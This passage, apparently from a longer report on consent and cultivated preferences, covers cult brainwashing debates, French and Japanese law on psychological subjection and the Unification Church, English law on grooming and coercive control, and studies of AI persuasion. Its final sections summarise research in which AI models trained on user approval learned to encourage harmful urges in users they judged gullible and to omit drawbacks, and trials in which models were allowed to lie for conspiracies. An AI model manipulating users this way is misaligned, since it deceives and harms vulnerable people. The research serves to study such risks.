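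Most converts who left had been living among other members, so they lost their commitment while the influence was still going on. So did many people brought up in the church, since Barker later found that a large majority of the first cohort of members' children had left it. This is encouraging evidence that upbringing has limits, although a person can leave a church and keep many of the values it taught her. But we can learn little from figures on leavers about the 40 guests in 1,000 who stayed. They may have stayed because the life suited them, or because leaving had become too frightening.

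### What former members say

Much of the testimony for brainwashing came from people who had left. Barker reviewed several studies of former members and found that those who had been through deprogramming condemned their old groups considerably more than those who left on their own. She also notes that people's accounts of joining and leaving become more selective over time. In the 1980s the sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left three such groups voluntarily. About two thirds said they were wiser for the experience, and only 9 percent said the group had duped or brainwashed them.

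Critics concluded that deprogrammers taught former members to describe themselves as victims. This is plausible, and it makes deprogramming look rather like brainwashing, since the deprogrammers held the convert until she adopted their account of her life. But parents may have been more likely to hire deprogrammers when a group was treating their child badly, which could also explain why these former members described themselves as victims. And a person may need help to recognise manipulation, just as the doctor's wife in Benson's example might need someone to tell her that her temperament is not an illness.

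So neither kind of former member is a neutral witness. The voluntary leavers' mild verdicts resemble the gladness of Harman's army recruit, because someone can be "wiser for the experience" and still have been wronged, as when a person learns a lot from being swindled.

### A rejected report and two court cases

In the 1980s the American Psychological Association asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. In May 1987 one of the association's boards declined to accept the task force's report, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. Opponents of brainwashing theory have often cited this decision as the profession's rejection of it, while supporters rightly point out that the board left the question open. But Singer had been free to present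 the best evidence available, and it did not persuade the reviewers.

Earlier that year the association had signed, and then withdrawn from, a brief criticising Singer's theory in a case before the California Supreme Court. David Molko, a young law graduate, met two church members in San Francisco in 1979. They denied any religious connection and took him to their country camps. He learned who they were only after nearly two weeks, but he stayed, later joined, and gave the church $6,000. He and another former member, Tracy Leal, brought the case after deprogrammers persuaded them to leave.

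The lower courts dismissed the claims, partly because Molko and Leal had known the church's identity before they joined. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), the state supreme court reversed much of that decision. It noted that experts disagreed about brainwashing and held that a jury should decide whether the two could still respond independently when they learned the truth. The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided the question.

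The court distinguished joining the church from undergoing the process that led to joining. It would not let a jury judge whether the church's beliefs were false, but it allowed a claim that members had lied to get people into a setting designed to convert them. Molko had agreed to dinner and a few days in the country, but nobody had asked whether he would accept an attempt to convert him. The woman in the savings case similarly agreed to talk to an assistant, but not to let it steer her. The court's reasoning also supports doubting that disclosure on the last day could repair her consent.

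Two years later, in *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a federal judge in California refused to let Singer or the sociologist Richard Ofshe testify about thought reform by religious groups. Steven Fishman, charged with mail fraud, had pleaded insanity and blamed the influence of the Church of Scientology. The judge excluded the testimony because scientists had not generally accepted the theory in cases without physical force. The two rulings can be reconciled because the *Molko* court asked whether there was a real factual dispute, while the *Fishman* court asked whether the science was settled enough for an expert to present. Singer and Ofshe later sued the American Psychological Association and several scholars, alleging a conspiracy against them, and lost.

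### Does brainwashing keep people in?

In *The Blacklisting of a Concept* (1997), Zablocki argued that most scholars of new religions had kept the concept of brainwashing from getting a fair scientific trial and had distorted it by treating it as a theory of recruitment. In his view, it was about how hard it is for veteran members to leave. If he was right, Barker's workshop figures are not a test of the theory, because they measure recruitment.

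In Zablocki's theory, a charismatic group attracts members by ordinary means, then tries to turn some of them into "deployable agents", who will keep obeying when nobody is watching. The process has three phases. First, the group breaks down the member's old convictions and ties. Next, it gets her to imitate its beliefs and rely on it for comfort. Finally, in a symbolic death and rebirth, she comes to regard the new convictions as her own and takes pride in them. Throughout, the group alternates harshness with affection and demands repeated confessions.

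According to the theory, a group has reason to indoctrinate its members only if this saves more resources on supervision than it takes. Suppose that members sell flowers alone in distant towns, that supervising them would take 50 hours a week, and that confession sessions take 20. If the sessions make supervision unnecessary, the group saves 30 hours a week. A group whose members all work in one building would save much less, so it should have less reason to brainwash them.

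Zablocki defines exit costs as what a member feels she would lose by leaving, and suggests measuring them by the bribe it would take to get her to leave. *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) presents brainwashing as only one of the things that raise exit costs. He compares the member to an abused wife who imagines she would lose more by leaving than she really would.

Anthony's main objection was that the theory assumed, without saying so, a loss of free will, which no experiment can detect. Zablocki replied that sociologists regularly study constraints on choice without denying that people choose. He also went through 98 statements from Anthony's critique and found none that was at once critical, relevant and correct. That result is suspiciously one-sided, but he seems to be right about free will. If a person stays because she is terrified of being alone, we can ask who made her so afraid without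 denying that she is choosing to stay.

Anthony's better objection was that Zablocki gave no clear way to tell brainwashing from ordinary religious commitment. A contented nun might also refuse a million dollars to leave her convent, so refusing a large bribe can't by itself be a sign that something has gone wrong. Anthony also proposed a minimum test, that groups trying to control every part of members' lives should lose fewer members than other groups do. He said Zablocki admitted there was no evidence of this. Zablocki could answer that such groups also drive many people away early on, but then researchers would need to compare members who had reached the same stage, and that comparison is still missing.

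The theory describes two problems for consent. In the first, a member wants to leave but is too frightened. Her preference has not changed, and the ordinary worry about voluntariness covers her case. In the second, which Zablocki calls hyper credulity, a member holds each belief with complete conviction but will exchange it for another whenever the leader does. Hyper credulity suggests a test for cultivated preferences that doesn't depend on their content or on whether the person approves of them. If the woman would want her accounts back within a few weeks of the assistant starting to praise her for managing her own money, then her wish in December followed the assistant's praise more than anything she had learned about her savings. A nun would pass the equivalent test if she would keep her faith even if her bishop lost his.

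### Whose interests does the theory serve?

Richardson argues that brainwashing theories suit the people who promote them, such as parents, therapists and leaders of rival religions. A parent finds it easier to believe that someone brainwashed her daughter than that her daughter rejected the family's way of life. Robbins, in *Constructing Cultist "Mind Control"*, similarly thinks the charge of brainwashing hides other conflicts between the accused movements and the wider society. Many people accepted the charge. *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims* cites a poll of 1,000 New York residents, taken before Moon's trial for tax evasion, in which 43 percent agreed that it takes brainwashing to move someone from organised religion to a cult.

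The Italian sociologist Massimo Introvigne makes a historical version of this argument. People once blamed black magic when someone converted to a despised faith, and later they blamed hypnosis. Introvigne regards brainwashing as the modern form of the same accusation.

These are good reasons to distrust the charge when someone makes it without evidence, but a convenient theory can still be true. The sceptics also had awkward ties to the movements. The Unification Church and other movements paid for conferences that many scholars attended, and the scholars argued publicly over whether they should go. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (Kent and Lindquist, 2020) suggests that sociologists lack a shared framework for settling such disputes, so political and ideological values affect which theories they accept.

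### Psychological subjection in French law

Some governments have legislated without waiting for agreement. France had since 2001 punished people who exploited someone's state of psychological subjection to get her to do something seriously harmful to herself, and a law of May 2024 also made it a crime to put or keep her in that state. Prosecutors must show that the accused used serious or repeated pressure, or techniques likely to impair her judgement, and that the subjection seriously damaged her health or led her to an act or omission that was seriously harmful to her. The basic penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. If the conduct ended before the 2024 law took effect, courts must apply the 2001 rule.

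Under this law, a victim's insistence that she acted willingly doesn't settle the matter, because the accused may have produced her willingness. Introvigne and other critics consider it a law against brainwashing under another name. They have reason to worry that judges will infer the subjection from the harm, and so treat any religious sacrifice as a sign of manipulation. If a novice gives away her inheritance, for example, many relatives would call that seriously harmful. The requirement of pressure or techniques should protect her convent, but only if courts demand separate proof of it.

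The company in the savings case would probably escape punishment, even if a court found that its slanted feedback could impair judgement. The woman's health hasn't suffered, and paying an accurately disclosed fee for competent management is hardly a serious harm. French law therefore punishes the worst results of cultivating a preference, but leaves open whether consent from such a preference is valid.

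### A promise not to ask for the money back

Japan's Supreme Court dealt with consent more directly in July 2024. A follower of the Unification Church had given the church more than 100 million yen. In 2015, when she was 86, she signed a notarised promise never to reclaim the money, and the church filmed her confirming it. About six months later, doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease. She and her daughter sued, and the lower courts enforced the promise.

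The Supreme Court ruled the promise void as contrary to public policy. It considered her age and health, the church's psychological influence over her, its part in preparing the document, and how much she stood to lose by signing. It then sent the case back to the Tokyo High Court to decide whether the church had raised the donations unlawfully.

Her promise was a kind of subsequent consent, since the church was using it to protect donations she had made years earlier. The court could cite the fact that the document gave her nothing and that the church had spent years building the loyalty it now relied on, so it did not have to decide whether her faith was her own or whether anyone had brainwashed her. But her age and probable dementia make the case easier than most. A case involving a healthy forty-year-old follower who signed the same promise would better test whether influence alone can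 void an agreement.

In 2022, a man whose mother had given the church ruinous sums shot the former prime minister Shinzo Abe. The larger case against the church began after the shooting, and the education ministry asked for its dissolution the next year. According to JURIST's *Japan district court orders disbandment of controversial Unification Church* (2025), the Tokyo District Court found that the church's ways of soliciting donations were torts under civil law, meaning wrongs for which victims can claim damages. The church loses its tax exemption and must liquidate its assets, according to ABC News' *A Japanese court orders the dissolution of the Unification Church, report says*. The order doesn't forbid anyone to believe or worship.

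The Tokyo High Court upheld the order in March 2026. The presiding judge called dissolution "necessary and inevitable" even allowing for its effect on followers' religious freedom, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order* (2026). On 22 June a four-justice Supreme Court bench unanimously rejected the church's final appeal. It was the first such order the court had finalised on the basis of civil wrongs, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church* (2026). Liquidators are still working to repay donors, the newspaper *Shimotsuke Shimbun* reports.

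Introvigne (2026), in *Japan's Supreme Court Confirms the Dissolution of the Unification Church*, calls the ruling rushed and thinly reasoned, and blames political pressure and a hostile press for the outcome. He also objects that the government reinterpreted the law on religious corporations to make dissolution possible. That objection deserves a serious answer because dissolution, unlike a ruling that voids one woman's promise, affects every follower, including those who gave freely and want nothing back.

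Kim (2026) reported in the South Korean magazine *Sisa Journal* in August that the church was still guiding Japanese believers to donate, appealing to them to help free its leader, whom they call True Mother. These believers almost certainly know what the courts have found. They may have kept their faith after hearing the worst about their church, or the church may have taught them beforehand to regard such findings as persecution, and they would make the same donation in either case.

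## How does the law treat consent that follows grooming or coercive control?

Japan's Supreme Court could void an elderly follower's promise without deciding whether her faith was her own, but English criminal courts often have to answer a similar question about consent. Rape is penetration without consent, so if a man spends years grooming a girl to agree to sex and she then agrees, a jury may have to decide whether her agreement counts as consent.

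Lawmakers can deal with consent that follows grooming or coercive control in three main ways. They can disregard it because of the victim's age or the other person's role, let a jury treat the grooming as evidence that the victim did not really consent, or punish the grooming or control itself. The law in England and Wales does all three.

### What grooming and coercive control involve

Grooming means winning a child's trust, and often her family's, to abuse her sexually and keep her quiet. In a 2020 model by the psychologist Georgia Winters and colleagues, the abuser chooses a vulnerable child, gains access to her, isolates her and builds trust. He then gets her used to sexual talk and touch, and after the abuse he keeps her loyal and silent.

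The facts of the Court of Appeal's *R v Stuart Allen Gray* (2025) follow this order closely. The victim, C, grew up in a remote area, where her devout parents taught her at home. She was 11 or 12 when she met Gray, a man in his fifties who worked with her sister. He phoned her regularly, praised her, and convinced her that they were both angels and that she would die young without his protection. He began abusing her when she was 13. She moved in with him at 16 and broke away at about 20.

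Researchers reconstruct the stages of grooming mostly from what offenders and survivors remember, and the early stages can look like ordinary kindness. In a 2016 experiment, Winters and Elizabeth Jeglic found that people who already knew a man had abused a child overestimated how easily they would have spotted the danger.

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour by which one person dominates the daily life of a partner or relative. The American sociologist Evan Stark made the idea influential in *Coercive Control* (2007). He argued that police who treated each assault as a separate incident missed the pattern of violence, intimidation, isolation and petty rules about money, clothes and housework. He thought the main harm was the loss of liberty, which he compared to what hostages suffer.

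Stark drew heavily on cases from his own forensic work, which were probably more severe than most. A broader meta-analysis by Susanne Lohmann and colleagues found moderate correlations between coercive control and both post-traumatic stress (0.32) and depression (0.27). These correlations support Stark's claim that control does harm, but they are close to those for psychological abuse in general, so they don't show that control does a distinct kind of harm.

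Coercive control and grooming threaten consent in different ways. Stark stressed that controlled women go on resisting where they can, so many of them comply without wanting to. Their partners have restricted their options more than changed their desires. A groomer more often tries to make the victim want what he wants, or at least believe that she does. Gray both restricted options and tried to shape desires in this way.

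### Ruling consent out by age or role

Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a child under 13 cannot legally consent to sex. An adult who has sex with a child of 13 to 15 also commits a crime, even if the child agrees, unless the adult reasonably believes the child is at least 16. The limit rises to 18 if the adult holds a position of trust, such as a teacher or care-home worker. Parliament added sports coaches and religious leaders in 2022. The higher limit does not apply to married couples or to lawful relationships that began before the position of trust.

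A girl of 17 can consent to sex with a 40-year-old stranger but not with her teacher. A teacher has so much opportunity to cultivate a student's feelings that lawmakers preferred not to make a court examine each case. The rule doesn't imply that her feelings for him are false.

Courts have sometimes considered the victim's wishes at sentencing. In one appeal published by the National Archives, the judges held that consent was irrelevant to the offence but relevant to mitigation. But the Court of Appeal ruled in 2013 that it was wrong to shorten a sentence because a victim under 16 had encouraged the offence. The London solicitors' association LCCSA reports in *Re Attorney General's Reference (No. 53 of 2013)* (2013) that the court regarded the victim's vulnerability as a reason for a heavier sentence.

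A child's wishes could also affect the charge. An adult who had sex with a girl of 14 was guilty of sexual activity with a child whatever she wanted, but he was guilty of rape only if she did not consent. Police and prosecutors who thought she had been willing could therefore choose the lesser charge or drop the case.

The UK government asked Baroness Louise Casey to examine how the authorities had handled child sexual abuse by groups of men. Her audit covered more than 100 prosecutions, reviews, inquiries and initiatives, according to the *Full briefing on the Casey Audit into Group-Based Child Sexual Exploitation* (2025) from the Association of Directors of Children's Services. The briefing says such perpetrators "create the illusion of consent".

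The first recommendation of Casey's *National Audit on Group-Based Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2025) was to charge adults with rape if they have penetrative sex with a child under 16. According to the Home Secretary's *Oral statement to Parliament*, Casey recommended this after concluding that the authorities dropped or downgraded too many cases because they thought a child of 13 to 15 had consented or was "in love with" the perpetrator. By mid-2025, officials had selected more than 800 dropped grooming-gang cases for formal review, according to the law firm Olliers' *Baroness Casey Audit on Group-Based Child Sexual Exploitation (CSE)*. That figure includes cases that police dropped for other reasons, so it doesn't measure how often apparent consent was the reason.

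Parliament adopted the recommendation in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 81 creates an offence of rape of a child under 16. Only an adult can commit it, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Prosecutors will not have to prove a lack of consent. An adult who reasonably believed that a child of 13 to 15 was 16 or over will still have a defence. As of August 2026, the offence was not yet in force.

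A fixed age of consent is simple, but it treats an 18-year-old with a 15-year-old girlfriend much like a man of 50 who targets children. The justice minister Baroness Levitt promised a consultation on relationships between people close in age (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). On 24 November, the government also said it would consider a staggered age of consent (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight*, 2026). That could mean, for example, a higher age limit when the other person is much older.

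Canada already has more flexible rules. A child of 14 or 15 can consent to sex with someone less than five years older, if the older person isn't in a position of trust or exploiting the child. The Criminal Code also forbids sex with a 16- or 17-year-old in any relationship that exploits them. A judge may infer exploitation from the age gap, how the relationship developed, and how much control or influence the older person had. This comes closer to addressing Enoch and Pettigrew's concern, because the judge considers how the relationship led to the agreement. But it also makes it harder for a couple to know in advance whether sex would be illegal.

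### Treating grooming as evidence that there was no consent

Where neither age nor role settles the matter, the English test for consent is whether the person agreed by choice and had the freedom and capacity to choose. The Court of Appeal has had to decide what a jury may conclude when a victim agreed, or said she did, after being groomed.

In *R v Robinson* (2011), a girl of 12 never told the defendant to stop. Lord Justice Elias held that grooming does not necessarily cancel consent. He pointed out that many seducers use gifts, insincere compliments and false promises, and that a successful seduction is not rape for that reason alone. But if a girl is too young to fully understand what she is doing, and has acquiesced more than agreed, a jury may find that she unwillingly went along with something she did not want.

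*R v C* (2012) extended this reasoning to an adult. A man faced 18 charges of abusing his stepdaughter when she was between 5 and 25, according to LCCSA's *R v AC* (2012). He said that they had no sexual relationship before she was 16 and that she consented after that. There was a good deal of evidence that she appeared to consent as an adult. The judges held that once the jury was sure he had abused her as a child, and that the abuse reflected his dominance over her, it could, but did not have to, find that her later consent was "apparent, not real", as Mental Health Law Online's *C v R* (2012) summarises the decision.

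The leading case is *R v Ali* (2015), in which the prosecution said that men had targeted girls and groomed them until they complied. Lord Justice Fulford agreed that grooming does not always cancel consent, but said it makes a lack of consent a serious possibility. Grooming can limit a victim's understanding of what is happening, make her so dependent that she merely submits, or leave her unable to tell submission from agreement. So prosecutors do not need a victim who says she did not consent, and a judge should usually let the jury decide whether she did. The Court of Appeal applied the same principle in *R v Hassan Syed Basharat & Anor* (2024).

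The hardest case for this approach is the Court of Appeal's *Regina v David Taylor* (2022). Taylor was deputy head of a boarding school for children with behavioural problems. Around 1990 he had sex at least ten times with a pupil aged between 14 and 16. At 42, having had no contact with him since leaving the school, she told police, "It was all consensual." She repeated in court that she had known what she was doing and was not making a complaint. The jury convicted him of rape, and the judges upheld the verdict. They said an abuser may cause his victim to see her own acquiescence as consent.

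In the Court of Appeal case *R v Tahir Yasin & Ors* (2026), the complainant was 14 or 15 and living in children's homes when she met Yasin. She accepted in evidence that she had consented every time, and at their first meeting she had refused one sexual act and agreed to another. The defence argued that this showed she could choose. The trial judge replied that she was isolated, craved attention and had been groomed by someone, so her own view did not settle the matter. The jury convicted Yasin of eight rapes.

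These judges reason that the victim did not want the sex, as in *Robinson*, did not understand it, or did not feel free to refuse it. They do not quite reason that her desire was genuine but came about in a bad way. Even in Gray's case, C said she would not have been there without the beliefs he had given her. A woman who thinks she will die if she leaves is in much the same position as one facing a threat. In *Jheeta, Regina v* (2007), a man invented problems for an adult woman and convinced her that sex with him would solve them, and the judge said he had deprived her of her freedom to choose.

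*Taylor* comes closest to judging the desire itself, because the woman described neither fear nor false beliefs. On Enoch's account, it would be enough to undermine her consent that a man responsible for her care had wronged her and so shaped what she wanted. English judges can't give that reason directly, because the legal test concerns freedom and capacity, so they have to say that what she took for agreement was really acquiescence.

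Cases are also difficult when the man who relies on a girl's agreement did not groom her himself. In *R. v Adalat Sajid* (2022), a Court of Appeal case, the defence had argued at trial that Sajid neither groomed the complainant nor knew that others had, but the judge still let the case go to the jury. Similarly, in Enoch's example, a friend accepts a musician's instruments after someone else has lied to the musician about her talent. The musician's permission may be weak even if the friend is blameless. Rape law also separates the two questions, since a jury can convict only if it finds both that the complainant did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe she did.

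### Punishing the conduct itself

Lawmakers can also make the cultivation itself a crime. Under section 15 of the 2003 Act, an adult who has communicated with a child under 16 commits an offence if he meets her, or sets out to meet her, intending to abuse her. Section 15A, added later, covers sexual messages to a child. Neither offence requires proof that the child objected or that any abuse followed. Since 29 June 2026, under the 2026 Act, grooming someone under 18 also makes a range of sexual offences more serious at sentencing. This rule applies even if somebody else did the grooming, provided the offender knew or should have known about it.

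Adults have less protection from this kind of law. The main offence, under section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, is repeatedly or continuously controlling or coercing a partner or family member. It carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the behaviour had a serious effect on the victim, meaning that she feared violence at least twice or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted her daily life. The jury convicted Gray of this offence as well as rape.

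Because of that requirement, the most complete control may escape punishment. A woman whose partner has brought her to want his rules may feel no alarm. Scotland's Domestic Abuse Act of 2018 instead requires prosecutors to show that a reasonable person would expect the behaviour to cause physical or psychological harm, and that the accused intended such harm or was reckless about it. They don't have to show that the victim suffered any. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

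Few recorded offences of coercive control lead to conviction. Police in England and Wales recorded about 4,200 in the year to March 2017 and about 45,000 in the year to March 2024. The increase probably reflects better recognition more than changes in behaviour. In 2019, when police were recording roughly 25,000 a year, courts convicted only about 300 people for whom this was the main offence, a count that excludes people convicted of something more serious at the same time. The children's charity NSPCC counted just over 7,000 recorded offences of sexual communication with a child, a form of grooming, across the UK in 2023/24.

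### Which technique judges the victim's desires?

| Technique | Example | What the court must decide about the victim | Does it judge her desires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling consent out | a teacher who has sex with a pupil of 17 | her age and his role | No |
| Treating grooming as evidence | a rape trial after years of grooming | whether she agreed freely and with understanding | Partly, since the jury may reject her own account of what she wanted |
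| Punishing the conduct | meeting a child after grooming | her age | No |
| Punishing the conduct | coercive control under section 76 | whether it frightened or seriously distressed her | No, although her feelings about the control matter |

The first technique gives the most protection against someone who is good at changing desires, because the victim's enthusiasm, however strong, will not help him. It also takes away choices that some people would have made for good reasons. In the savings case, a similar rule might forbid any assistant that advises people about money from managing their accounts. No court would have to decide how the woman came to want the transfer, but the rule would also stop the woman who had asked for help in letting go of her accounts.

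Section 76 wouldn't apply to the company, since it is neither her partner nor a relative and she isn't distressed. A court using the second technique would probably find that she agreed freely, because she is an adult who understands the terms and could refuse without losing anything. The seducer Lord Justice Elias describes also uses insincere compliments, and the law doesn't intervene when he succeeds.

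### Vagueness, proof and adults' freedom to choose

Critics say that "grooming" is too vague a word for criminal law. The judges in *Taylor* partly agreed, calling it an imprecise term with no hard border, though they added that people can recognise grooming when they see it. They said a jury needn't apply the label and should ask only whether the victim genuinely consented. That approach works in a rape trial but not under the new sentencing rule, because there the judge must decide whether the offender groomed someone, and the 2026 Act doesn't define the word. The vagueness does less harm in sentencing, since the rule affects only people already convicted of a sexual offence.

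Proof is a more serious problem. If a woman's insistence that she consented can itself be a sign of grooming, it is hard to see what she could say to clear the defendant. In *Taylor*, the judges accepted that a complainant's word is weighty evidence and should occasionally lead a judge to stop a case. But they also treated the woman's remark that she "was young and it shouldn't have happened" as a telling sign that the defendant had distorted her perception. An adult could easily say the same about something she had really agreed to at 15.

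Other evidence supported the verdict better. Two other pupils described a similar start to the abuse, and the school was responsible for the girl's care. In Gray's case, police found thousands of messages going back to 2012. The trial judge at first doubted that the prosecution could prove rape without evidence that C said no, but changed his mind after reading a summary of this material. Such evidence shows what the defendant did, so a jury doesn't have to rely on a theory about the victim's mind.

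Jurors may also distrust a victim because she stayed or seemed affectionate. The government plans to make judges warn juries against harmful assumptions about rape unless a warning is unnecessary, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Moves to Stop Rape Victims Being Judged* (2026). Such a warning should stop jurors from assuming that a woman consented because she stayed, but it gives them no reason to assume that she didn't consent.

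The age rule avoids much of this difficulty. The old law that applied to Taylor gave prosecutors only a year to charge a man with intercourse with a girl of that age, which probably explains why the jury had no lesser charge to consider. If the 2026 offence had been in force at the time, nobody would have needed to tell a 42-year-old woman that she was wrong about whether she had consented.

That solution isn't available for adults, and critics worry here about people's freedom to choose their relationships. After *R v C*, a woman whose partner groomed her as a child might say at 30 that she loves him and wants to stay, and a jury could still disbelieve her. The judges didn't say when her consent would become real again, and that is hard to determine. Their doubt depended on the stepfather's own abuse and continuing dominance, so a new partner who had not abused or dominated the same woman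 could rely on her agreement in the ordinary way.

Laws against coercive control raise the same worry about couples who choose an unequal marriage. Section 76 largely avoids it by requiring fear or serious distress, so the self-denying wife's husband commits no offence if she is content. He might commit one in Scotland if he had pressed her to go hungry and a court thought harm was likely, although he could argue that his behaviour was reasonable in the circumstances. Scottish law better protects a woman whose husband has taught her not to mind, but a court may have to set aside her own view of her marriage to protect her.

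## How far can AI systems change what people want?

Studies of AI influence show that AI is very good at changing what people believe and which policies they support. It is much less clear that AI can give people lasting new desires, and hardly anyone has tested this. Most of these studies use conversations of about 15 minutes, whereas a jury deciding whether grooming produced a woman's agreement may have years of messages to read.

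### Beliefs, attitudes and desires

A belief is about how things are, an attitude is approval or disapproval of something, and a desire is wanting something to happen. In the savings case, the woman might come to believe that the assistant earns better returns than she does, to approve of automated money management in general, or to want to stop managing her own money. She could have the belief and the attitude without the desire, just as a man can think gyms are good for people but never want to go to one.

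Correcting a person's belief is one way to find out whether an AI assistant changed only that belief or also what she wants. If someone who let an assistant manage her accounts learns that its returns are no better than hers and wants the accounts back, she probably wanted good returns all along. If she still wants the assistant to manage them, her desires changed too. A lasting desire should also persist for months after the conversations stop, and it should affect what she does even when acting on it means giving something up.

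A single action is weak evidence of a desire, since people sometimes agree to things just to end a conversation. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), on AI avatars and environmental behaviour, notes that persuasive AI's effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable.

### Changing beliefs

AI can move beliefs towards the truth or away from it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Both versions changed people's average belief substantially. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people who heard the case against it. But later corrections reversed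 the effect.

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports how much a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories under different conditions. Belief fell by about 12 points when the model supplied facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, and by about 9 points when people knew it would try to persuade them. Neither drop was detectably different from the standard version's. The model did clearly worse only when it was barred from using evidence and reasoned argument.

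By Colburn's test, this influence is not covert, because it works about as well on people who can see what the model is doing. Simon (2026) similarly says in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. But people may inspect the reasons badly, like those who believed the model's case for a conspiracy.

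### Changing opinions in a quarter of an hour

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured attitudes across three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

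The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models beat them by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching and still lost by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

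The AI normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 under this restriction. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought the AI had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had. Making many claims quickly suits arguments about policy, but it is less obvious that this could make someone love music or stop caring about her independence.

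Most of the change in opinion also faded. When the researchers asked again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month. The participants in Hackenburg's experiments were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, so the results may not hold for people who choose to talk to an assistant they already trust.

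### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured charitable giving. They hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for several years. People talked to a canvasser or an AI model for about ten minutes and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

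About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and detected no effect of either conversation. Of their experiments, this comes closest to testing lasting desire, and it suggests that the AI got people to give once without making them more generous. The stakes were low, though, and the researchers could have missed a small lasting change.

The conversations that change opinions may not be the ones that change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT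 and others with another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed how they split the money.

AI can also change a choice by appealing to values that people already hold. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 people decide whether to change American defence spending. Some talked to a neutral chatbot, and others to one that framed the question in terms of pacifism or economic conservatism. The framed chatbots changed people's choices, but a third of conservatives resisted the one that favoured a decrease, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured an increase. This suggests that the chatbots worked with people's values and did not replace them.

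Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI got people to buy things and to change their moral stance. A purchase alone doesn't show a new desire, since the buyer may already have wanted something similar.

### Handing over judgement

Outside experiments, people start the conversations themselves, and some ask the assistant to judge for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers had Claude models classify the conversations to protect users' privacy. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

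They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Value judgements were at risk when users relied on the assistant to settle moral questions. A user might ask "am I wrong?" about a quarrel with her partner, and accept the assistant's verdict that he was "toxic". Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distortion.

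Someone can ask an assistant for a verdict without adopting its values. A woman who asks whether her partner is manipulative may know how she wants him to treat her and only need help interpreting what he does. So the researchers also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user regretting sending a message the assistant had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, and no signs of distorted value judgements.

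That last result is not very reassuring, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and said so. The woman in the savings case would not have appeared in their count, because she is glad about the change. The classifications are also rough. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

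In a separate sample of conversations that users chose to rate, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the assistant, its users, or a change in who left ratings caused the increase.

### Training on approval

In that sample, users gave the risky conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This matters for the version of the savings case where the developers trained the assistant on users' ratings.

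In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on approval from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them, so the model learned to encourage them. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from background details that made them seem gullible or dependent, and it behaved appropriately with everyone else. Using other models to filter out harmful conversations during training helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

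This is good evidence about what training can reward, and it fits Carroll and colleagues' formal model of influence. But it is not evidence that people's desires change, because the researchers had set up the simulated users to want the drugs already. In another setting, users were undecided about doing something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead. The researchers call that set-up unrealistic.

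Developers can train AI systems with a scoring model instead of directly on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts, designed to bring out disempowering answers, to test a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. Training with such a model may encourage dependence less than training on raw ratings would, but it doesn't reliably discourage it.

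### Tracking a changing preference

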